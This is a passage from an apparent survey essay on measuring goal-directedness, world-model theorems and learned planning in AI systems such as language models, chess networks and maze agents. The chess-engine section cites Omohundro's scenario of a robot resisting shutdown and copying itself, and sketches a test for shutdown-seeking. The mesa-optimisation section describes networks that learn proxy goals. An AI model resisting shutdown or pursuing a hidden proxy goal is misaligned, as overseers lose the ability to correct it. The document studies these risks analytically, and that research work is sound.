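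To estimate the best possible result, the researchers tested the model on each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the test program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones.

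Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap between its abilities and its use of them, but did not close it.

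The goal-directedness scores differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and building two equal towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the best their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was its only job, but no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower. The models also ranked similarly across tasks, which is some evidence that the ratio measures a stable trait.

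The test covers only the goal in a model's instructions, so a model with a low score may still have other goals. For example, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. The method also assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one.

This test is less useful for a route finder or a thermostat, because effort is informative only when a system could have done less. These programs run the same procedure every time and have no spare abilities to hold back, so they would score close to 1 on their own tasks.

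### A language model in a maze

The three tests described so far examine only behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examines the inside of the system. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, in mazes of 7 to 15 squares a side. The model saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers generated 300 mazes, from open grids to mazes with no circular paths, and ran the model ten times in each.

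Researchers compared a model's moves through mazes with optimal routes from A\*, a standard search program. A\* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest possible total length, which is the number of steps so far plus the fewest that would remain if there were no walls. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in the mazes with the most walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as preferring to go right.

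A\* would score 100% on this comparison because its routes set the standard. The system that pursued the goal most reliably in this study was therefore a route finder, which computes a path and does nothing more with it. A system can score highly for reaching a goal without being as broad as a language model or resembling a person.

Three further mazes contained a key:

- In one, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed the key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.
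- In another, the researchers removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key.
- The last had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. A\* would never detour for a useless key, because its calculation doesn't include keys unless somebody adds them. The language model's broad training added an influence on its behaviour that the narrow program lacks.

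The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the contents of each square with about 70–75% accuracy. It placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but was much worse at locating walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, was 39% accurate in the mazes where the first probe did best.

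The researchers then checked the model's moves against this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been optimal if the map had been correct. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these matches could be coincidences, because there are only four directions and two are often equally good. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze (about 87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%). The researchers found a better fit when they allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to match.

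Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about the maze in writing and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to contain some information about a plan several steps long, but the probe can't reliably read a detailed plan from it.

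A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. The replacement changed the model's moves only when it was made in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The study provides evidence of an internal map and a rough plan, but does not establish that they cause the model's moves.

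The results also apply only to mazes that the model could see in full. When the researchers hid parts of the maze, the model needlessly retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same, so the researchers left such mazes out of the main study.

### The case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosopher Nina Rajcic and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a system fits the framework somebody has chosen for it.

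They first take the cheese out of the mouse's maze. No path now leads to cheese, so all paths are equally good for getting it, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. They conclude that a definition based on optimal behaviour is too permissive, since any behaviour is optimal for a goal that is out of reach. They concede in a footnote that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but zero is also the highest score possible in this maze.

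A score of zero seems right if we treat MEG as a measure of evidence. We learn very little about whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it where there is none, and the remedy is to add some. The zero doesn't show that the mouse doesn't want cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues warn against this kind of inference.

In the next example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is again as good as any other for ending up in the hole, so MEG is still zero as long as all paths count as equally good. But if the objective is to fall in as soon as possible, a mouse that takes the shortest path may score highly. Similarly, in a lost chess position, no move is better than another for winning against a perfect opponent, so every defender scores zero for winning. A stubborn defender's same moves may still score highly if we describe the goal as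 delaying defeat.

A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. The same behaviour often fits several descriptions. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. In MacDermott and colleagues' cliff experiment, the best policy for the four-square goal area always headed for the nearest squares. When an algorithm searched for the objective that best predicted this policy, the score rose from 18.9 to 35.4, because the policy looked like a determined attempt to reach only those squares. Someone who did not know how the researchers had produced the policy would probably have attributed the wrong goal to it.

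Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, since other methods might succeed. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could read the approximate position of a goal from a network's activity.

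Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with a classifier. They trained versions of a language model with feedback on either a few words of each text or all of them, as a stand-in for goals that reward few or many outcomes. Their classifier could tell the versions apart, even on a new set of problems, but it may have detected how the models were trained rather than whether they had goals.

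MEG is also hard to apply when agents interact, because it treats everything except the system as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Game-theoretic frameworks can handle this, but they need extra assumptions, and the calculations quickly become too large as the number of possible decisions grows.

### Measuring relative to a chosen goal

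In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They point out that we can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. An objective that gives every outcome a reward of zero fits any behaviour. They conclude that researchers must measure agency relative to a reference frame, which specifies where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables matter, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting.

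A policy's MEG score can be useful even though it depends on the objective, options and situations that researchers choose. Once they have fixed these, the score is a matter of calculation, just as two people who both measure a train's speed against the track will agree. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gives this reply to the worry that goals are only interpretations, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. Clark adds that a high score shows that behaviour fits some objective, but not that the objective is the system's own.

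The comparison with speed is limited because physicists know how to convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose a frame for agency. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Their objections are convincing against a claim to have found a system's one true goal, but much weaker against a claim such as "the goal of winning predicts this program's moves far better than chance does".

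### What a chess engine's score says about other goals

A strong chess engine scores high when the goal being tested is winning. Each position with 30 legal moves and one best move can add up to 4.9 bits to its score. The high score rules out luck as an explanation of the engine's play and lets us predict its moves in similar positions. It is reasonable to call the engine goal-directed within the game.

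We cannot learn from the score whether the engine has goals outside the game. Clark quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who warns that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off and break into other machines to copy itself. If such a robot chose the same moves as Stockfish, it would get the same score for winning. We also could not rule out such goals in Stockfish by measuring how strongly it aims to stay switched on. If its moves cannot affect when somebody switches it off, that score is zero by definition, whatever the engine is like inside.

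A better test would give the moves an outside effect. Suppose researchers wire the computer so that castling on the left side of the board delays the next shutdown by an hour, then try many positions where castling on either side is equally good. Since the engine might prefer the left for some chess-related reason, they would also have to reverse the wiring. A system that was trying to stay on, and knew about the wiring, would then start castling on the right. Stockfish would castle as before, because its search covers only chess positions.

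We can predict this from the engine's design, not its score. For a system whose workings we don't understand, success in one setting is a much weaker guide to what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an agent's actions in a new environment can be predicted from its behaviour alone, even if we assume that a world model guides them. A language model might play chess as well as a specialised engine, but it has also learned about computers, people and being switched off. To find out whether any of this affects its choices, researchers have to create situations in which winning and some other outcome require different choices. The test with the useless key did this on a small scale. When the door was locked, the model had to fetch the key to reach the goal, so nothing in its perfect record suggested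 that keys attracted it for any other reason.

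## Whether good performance requires a world model, goals and planning

A system's success in one setting is weak evidence about what it will do in another, but if it succeeds in enough settings, we might be able to infer what it must contain. The structural reading of the claim that optimisers must be agents is that anything that optimises well enough has an agent's internal parts. Since 2025, researchers have proved several theorems about one of those parts, the world model.

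### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A system with such an architecture might have a world model and a goal, and search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms so that the answer was both yes and useful.

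A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample. The table lists what an agent would do after every sequence of observations it might receive. It would behave exactly like the agent without containing a model, a goal or a search. Garrabrant answered that producing such a table might require running an agent-like search for its entries. A longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

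The Sphex wasp is a similar case. In the usual story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a short distance, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, however many times this happens. We could deny that the wasp is an agent, or treat it as part of a larger agent that includes the evolution of its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted to count evolution as agent-like to some degree, but thought that evolution alone might not produce much more than routines like this one.

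Stockfish's stored endgame tables are real lookup tables. People wrote the programs that computed them by working backwards from finished games. The longer version of the conjecture is consistent with this example, but only because people are somewhere in the history of all software. In judging whether such a table will itself pursue anything, its history is much less relevant than its contents, which are a list of positions and results.

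Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to turn the question into a claim that could be proved or disproved. Altair would take a large class of policies, run each in every environment of some class, and discard first the policies that perform badly and then those whose descriptions are too long. The question is then how much agent structure the remaining policies have. By agent structure, Altair means a world model, a planning module that uses it to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results.

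The limit on length rules out lookup tables, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. If there are ten possible observations at each step, a table that covers 20 steps needs more than 10²⁰ rows. A program that works out its actions from a model can be far shorter. Altair hopes that only policies with agent structure will be left as the runs get longer, the required performance rises and the permitted length falls. Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because most of the terms still lack definitions. There might also be a family of policies that perform perfectly without agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

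The answer also depends on the environments. Suppose they are all mazes without loops, and the only test is whether the policy ever reaches the end. Altair points out that following the left wall will always succeed, since it leads along both sides of every corridor. This policy is very short and needs no map or plan. It passes both of Altair's filters because the environments are so similar. If some mazes had loops or locked doors, or if the test required the shortest path, the same policy would often fail.

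### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model and a machine can react to it directly.

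In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states. The agent's current state and action determine the probability of moving to each possible next state, and these probabilities are fixed. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

Somebody gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

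- The goal depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.
- The failure rate δ limits how far the agent falls short. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot has to press a green or a red button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than *k* times.

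| *k* | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from the red button to the green one when *k* reaches 3. An observer who knows nothing about the door and never sees it pushed can work out from this switch that the door opens on between about 26% and 36% of pushes. If the task were to push the door 100 times, the range would narrow to between 29.6% and 30.6%. By repeating the test for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the whole world model.

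An imperfect robot gives less precise information. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might switch at 2 or 4 instead of 3. A longer task makes up for this, and Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a transition probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push of the door counts as two sub-goals and the button as one, so a goal with ten pushes and the button has a depth of 21. If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound at a depth of 2 is about 0.75, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 50 the bound is about 0.11. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an estimate accurate to about 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 5,000.

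The agent may still have no information about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the error bound at a depth of 50 is nearly 0.007, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. This could matter for safety, because a system competent at ordinary tasks may lack any information about an unusual accident.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered each agent's world model from its choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method, but evidence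 that training produces world models in systems designed without them has to come instead from examining trained networks.

Richens and colleagues argue that the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) proves much less than people sometimes cite it for, namely that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible will have a policy without randomness. That policy might be to take the same action in every state, which would not require a model of the environment.

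### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate goals, where success depends only on the very next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy cannot be used to bound any single transition probability.

Suppose a robot has one step to get into the next room, and it pushes the left door rather than the right one. This choice is optimal if the left door opens on 90% of pushes and the right one on 20%. It is also optimal if both doors open 90% of the time, or if neither ever opens, so the left door's probability of opening could be anything from 0 to 1. The proof applies this idea to the whole environment. If every action had the same effects, any policy would be optimal.

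Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from such a policy. This is true of each probability separately, but the policy does reveal something about how they compare, namely that the left door is at least as likely to open as the right one. A system with immediate goals needs to know which action is best, and it can know this without knowing how good any action is.

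A thermostat is close to this case. Its rule works as long as a cold room gets closer to 20 degrees with the heating on than with it off. The thermostat contains no estimate of how fast the room warms up or how likely the boiler is to fail. It would need such estimates only if it had to plan ahead, for example to have the room warm by seven o'clock using as little gas as possible.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see everything

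The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A robot that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin to choose between the green and red buttons and succeed half the time, whatever the door is like. The best possible chance of success is never more than 1, so this robot's failure rate is never more than 0.5, yet its choices carry no information about the door. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that may choose at random. If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the goal depth is 49, the error can be up to about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that never chooses at random.

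Cifuentes also shows that much simpler either-or goals are enough. Suppose the robot can bet either that the sticky door will open on one push or that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. The chance that it opens on one push is 0.30, and the chance that it stays shut is about 0.34 for three pushes and 0.24 for four. A perfect robot will therefore bet on three failures rather than one opening, but on one opening rather than four failures. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the chance of the door opening on one push is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

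Surprisingly, the theorem still holds if the agent cannot tell any state from any other, so even a blind robot must know its world to act in it. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so once the robot has pressed a button, it can move at random until it has pushed the door the right number of times. It needs knowledge only to choose the button. Because the goals refer to the door's real state, the robot can succeed without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot to which everything looked the same would need no knowledge. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, as it does in most real tasks.

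### Average performance and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, which is more realistic because a capable system may still fail badly at some tasks. In most of the tests, the agent bets on what would be observed after a given series of actions. If it bets against a result that has an 80% chance, it wins a quarter as often as it could have. An agent with a low average failure rate cannot make many mistakes this large, so it must contain information about which results are likely, at least where the odds are not close to even.

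Simple bets of this kind do not reveal exact probabilities, because an agent would make the same bet on a result with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Nayebi proves that we can recover the probabilities if we also let the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds, since its choice switches when the lottery becomes the better option.

Nayebi's theorems also cover memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, and neither bet is close to even. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the two histories must bet wrongly after one of them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that do not know which of several environments they are in. If a robot reaches identical junctions in two warehouses, and the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other,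 it must remember something that tells the warehouses apart. If the warehouses differ only in ways that never change the best action, the robot can treat them as the same place.

Nayebi applies the theorem about memory to "regimes", lasting conditions that change the right response to the same situation. For example, a rustle in a bush may usually mean prey in one season and a predator in another, so an animal that responds well in both must carry some information about which season it is in. Nayebi compares this information to emotions, which affect an animal's attention, learning and choices across many tasks, and says it resembles "functional primitives of emotion". Nayebi does not commit to any theory of emotion or make any claim about subjective experience.

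Even as a comparison, this goes some way beyond the theorem, which requires only that the agent's memory differ between the two regimes when the change of regime would reverse a clear bet. A heating controller with a stored setting for summer or winter meets this requirement, even though the setting affects only the heating. The theorem requires nothing if the tests involve only one regime. The rules of chess stay the same, so a chess engine can play perfectly without such a variable. As Nayebi puts it, different tests select for different internal structure, and no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test.

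### One fixed goal

Many narrow systems have only one objective. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the policy of such a system reveals about its environment. Each state carries a fixed reward, and the policy assigns one action to each state. The researchers begin by treating every possible environment as equally likely. They then ask how much an observer learns from being told which policy collects the most reward. If there are *n* states and *m* actions (*n* is no longer the goal depth), the answer is exactly

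*n* log₂ *m* bits

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. Each is the best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. If the effects of two actions are swapped in one state, the best policy stays the same except that it swaps those two actions in that state, so neither policy can be best more often than the other. Ties are too rare to matter. Learning the best policy therefore rules out all but about a millionth of the possible environments, which gives 20 bits of information about the environment.

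The environment has 40 combinations of a state and an action, each with ten possible results. The probabilities of those ten results must add up to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth, and the environment has 360 independent transition probabilities in total. Recording each one to the nearest thousandth takes about ten bits, so a reasonably accurate model of the environment would take about 3,600 bits. The best policy for one goal contains only a small fraction of that information.

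Writing the policy out as a list also takes twenty bits, two for each of its ten choices. Each bit carries information about the environment, but a system could store the whole policy as a table with ten entries and nothing else.

The formula gives the same answer for any reward, as long as some states are worth more than others. It also holds when only the next step counts, provided that the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, despite the apparent conflict, because the two results measure different things. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and only one of the states carries a reward. From the best policy, we can tell which action is more likely to lead to the reward from each state, which is one bit per state. Before we know the policy, we expect each action to lead to the reward half the time. Afterwards, we expect the better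 action to do so two thirds of the time, but its true probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The policy changes our expectations without limiting any single probability, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns only such limits.

Harwood and colleagues cover only optimal policies that have no memory and make no random choices. More importantly, they assume that all environments are equally likely, or at least that relabelling the actions makes no difference. Real environments are more orderly than this. The policy of staying against the left wall is the same in every maze, so it contains no information about which maze it is in. It succeeds because none of the mazes has loops. Whoever chose the policy needed to know that, but the policy doesn't need to represent it.

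### Partial competence and partial models

Most capable systems are between these extremes and can do many things, but some much better than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this unevenness is unavoidable for agents that have no memory and are less than optimal. For any failure rate below 100%, some goal is deep enough that such an agent will fail at it more often than that, because small shortfalls multiply. If an agent performs a step 99% as well as possible, and a goal requires that step 100 times in a row, its chance of success is only about 37% of the best possible.

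Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its policy must contain an accurate estimate of that transition. Poor performance on those goals is compatible with either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

In a maze with 625 states, the researchers tested which transitions an agent had modelled accurately. When they put a key and a door in places that passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door by nearly the shortest route, but when they put a pen and paper in places that failed, it often got stuck going in circles when its task was to write something. The test requires a good independent estimate of each transition's probability, so it can confirm that an agent's model is accurate but cannot reveal facts about an environment that nobody understands.

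The same agent can therefore have a good model of doors and a bad model of stationery. For instance, a narrow system that deals only with prices can perform well without a model of the people who might switch it off, though it may have one anyway if its training data included information about them.

### Information in a policy is not a planner

A book could list the fastest route between every two towns in a country without containing a map. A reader could still use it to work out a great deal about the roads, including many that no single route makes obvious. The reader could learn very little about them from a leaflet with one route and no map.

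The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about systems that resemble the book. A policy that works for many deep goals contains enough information to calculate a world model from it. This does not mean that the system has a separate part that serves as a map, and Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined, and describes how one system can learn both to predict and to act without separate models for each. Someone who looks for a distinct world model inside a capable network may therefore not find one, even if the information is there.

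A giant lookup table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem without planning. But according to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no table could hold an answer for each one. A real system would have to work out its answers when it needed them, and predicting the results of possible actions is an obvious way to do that. Very general agents will therefore probably do something like planning, though this argument is not a proof. Altair's project is an attempt to find one.

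The reply is much weaker for narrow systems. The endgame tables exist, and the rule of staying against the left wall can be described in one sentence. When there are few goals, or the environments have a lot in common, a stored list or a simple rule can perform as well as a planner.

None of these theorems shows that a system has goals of its own. Richens and colleagues study an agent that has to pursue whichever goal it is given. The maintenance robot could be excellent at fetching engineers on request and do nothing between requests. In Nayebi's tests of memory, the agent bets on the results of actions that somebody else has specified, and its bets do not affect the environment. A pure forecaster could pass those tests, and would need the same information and memory as an agent that passed them. An accurate world model is therefore poor evidence of agency, since systems that pursue goals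 in a complicated world and systems that only answer questions about it will probably both need one.

The theorems do not apply to the route finder, which is given the travel times along with the list of stops and so can find a global optimum without learning a model. Stockfish does plan with a model, the rules of chess. Its programmers chose this design because it works well, but the endgame tables show that perfect play does not strictly require it.

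World-steering is more demanding. The imagined system that holds the price of copper steady has only one goal, but every strike or tariff may change how its actions affect the price. Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem, by two of them, that any agent performing well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model (a model of what causes what). They argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment. The world-model part of the structural claim is therefore well supported for a system that has to overcome many kinds of obstacles, even if it has a single, simple target.

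Richens and colleagues conclude from the same results that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which is very hard because the world is complicated, unpredictable and only partly visible. A developer who only needs shorter delivery routes or better chess moves can avoid most of that work.

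## What has been found inside trained narrow systems

Stockfish plans because its programmers gave it a search algorithm. But nobody writes the procedure that a trained neural network follows, so a network trained for one narrow job might contain a planner that its developers never asked for. In 2019 researchers could do little but argue about whether this would happen. They have since found plans inside networks that play chess and networks that solve box-pushing puzzles.

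### Why training might produce a search

Training is a search through the possible settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues argue that on some tasks the best settings will make the network run its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser.

Their main argument compares two ways of finding good actions. Training can find them in advance and store the results as heuristics, or rules of thumb. Alternatively, it can build a network that works out what to do when a situation arises. Suppose a task has *N* situations, each needing a completely different policy, and training can do *P* bits of optimisation in total. If it spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that can do *x* bits of its own in every situation, the total for each situation is

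(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of the network's own ability uses 50 of it. With ten situations, using all of *P* for heuristics gives 100 bits per situation, while using it all for search gives 20. With 1,000 situations, heuristics give only 1 bit per situation, while search still gives 20.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The least realistic assumption is probably that the situations have nothing in common, since a heuristic such as "keep the king safe" helps in a vast number of chess positions.

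They also argue that a search can be a short way to describe complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze is much longer than a general procedure for solving mazes. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver even when the training data contains only one maze.

They expected no internal search in a network trained on noughts and crosses, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. But a network that played chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search. They suggested restricting the tasks used in training to make internal search less likely. However, even a narrow subject can contain an enormous number of situations. In chess, for example, nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before.

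The worry is that a network with its own search may also have its own objective. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. The program might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would get the same training score either way. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

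### Why training might favour heuristics

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a reply from August 2022, accepts that a search can be short but denies that training rewards shortness. (Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors.) Human programmers like short programs because their time is limited. Training instead selects for the best result from a network of fixed size, which can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it answers. Within that limit, a search uses computation that could have gone into better heuristics. The post concludes that a trained network may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

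The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. It also leaves open whether training produces controllers, which can pursue a target without comparing candidates. Replying to a comment about human abilities, the author expected that AlphaZero's network, run without the program's usual search, did not search internally. The author was less sure of this than about other systems because AlphaZero's network is trained to imitate the results of a search.

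Another commenter objected to the post's definition of search as evaluating many candidates, arguing that good general methods spend little time on individual candidates and much more on sub-problems and analogies. If search includes such methods, a network could search without doing anything like going through a list.

### Strong chess without a built-in search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without examining the opponent's replies. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move available in 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict them. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

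The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with its search (95.6%). Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But its rating against other programs was 2299, well below the 2713 of the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates.

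This is an example of doing the optimisation in advance. Computing the estimates took Stockfish the equivalent of about 24 years on one machine, and the network learned to approximate them without repeating the search.

The program also sometimes failed to finish off games that it was winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues had scored every forced checkmate in the training data as 100%, so the network rated a win in three moves and a win in five about equally. Because it did not remember its earlier choices, it might begin one winning plan, switch to another, and eventually draw or lose. The researchers had to use Stockfish to help it finish. A very strong player can therefore lack the persistence to carry out a plan even within a single game.

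Ruoss and colleagues left out a search around their network, but they did not establish whether the network looks ahead internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network without an external search, which finds a famous long king walk that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. We have to look inside the network to tell whether a move like this comes from planning or from a good heuristic.

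### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the engine's usual search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists at every layer.

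The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss their importance. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

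Replacing the numbers for the landing square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, replacing the numbers for even the most sensitive of the other squares reduced the probability only to about 37% on average.

The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control how strongly one square draws on information from another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero reduced the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%.

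Finally, a probe read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy. The other two experiments show that the network uses this information to choose the first move. Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but the study did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers more than one line of play. In positions with two good lines, interfering with the squares used by one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found weak traces of the player's fourth move, the seventh counting both sides. How far ahead the network looked depended heavily on the type of position.

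The network's planning does not always decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these solutions ended in checkmate.

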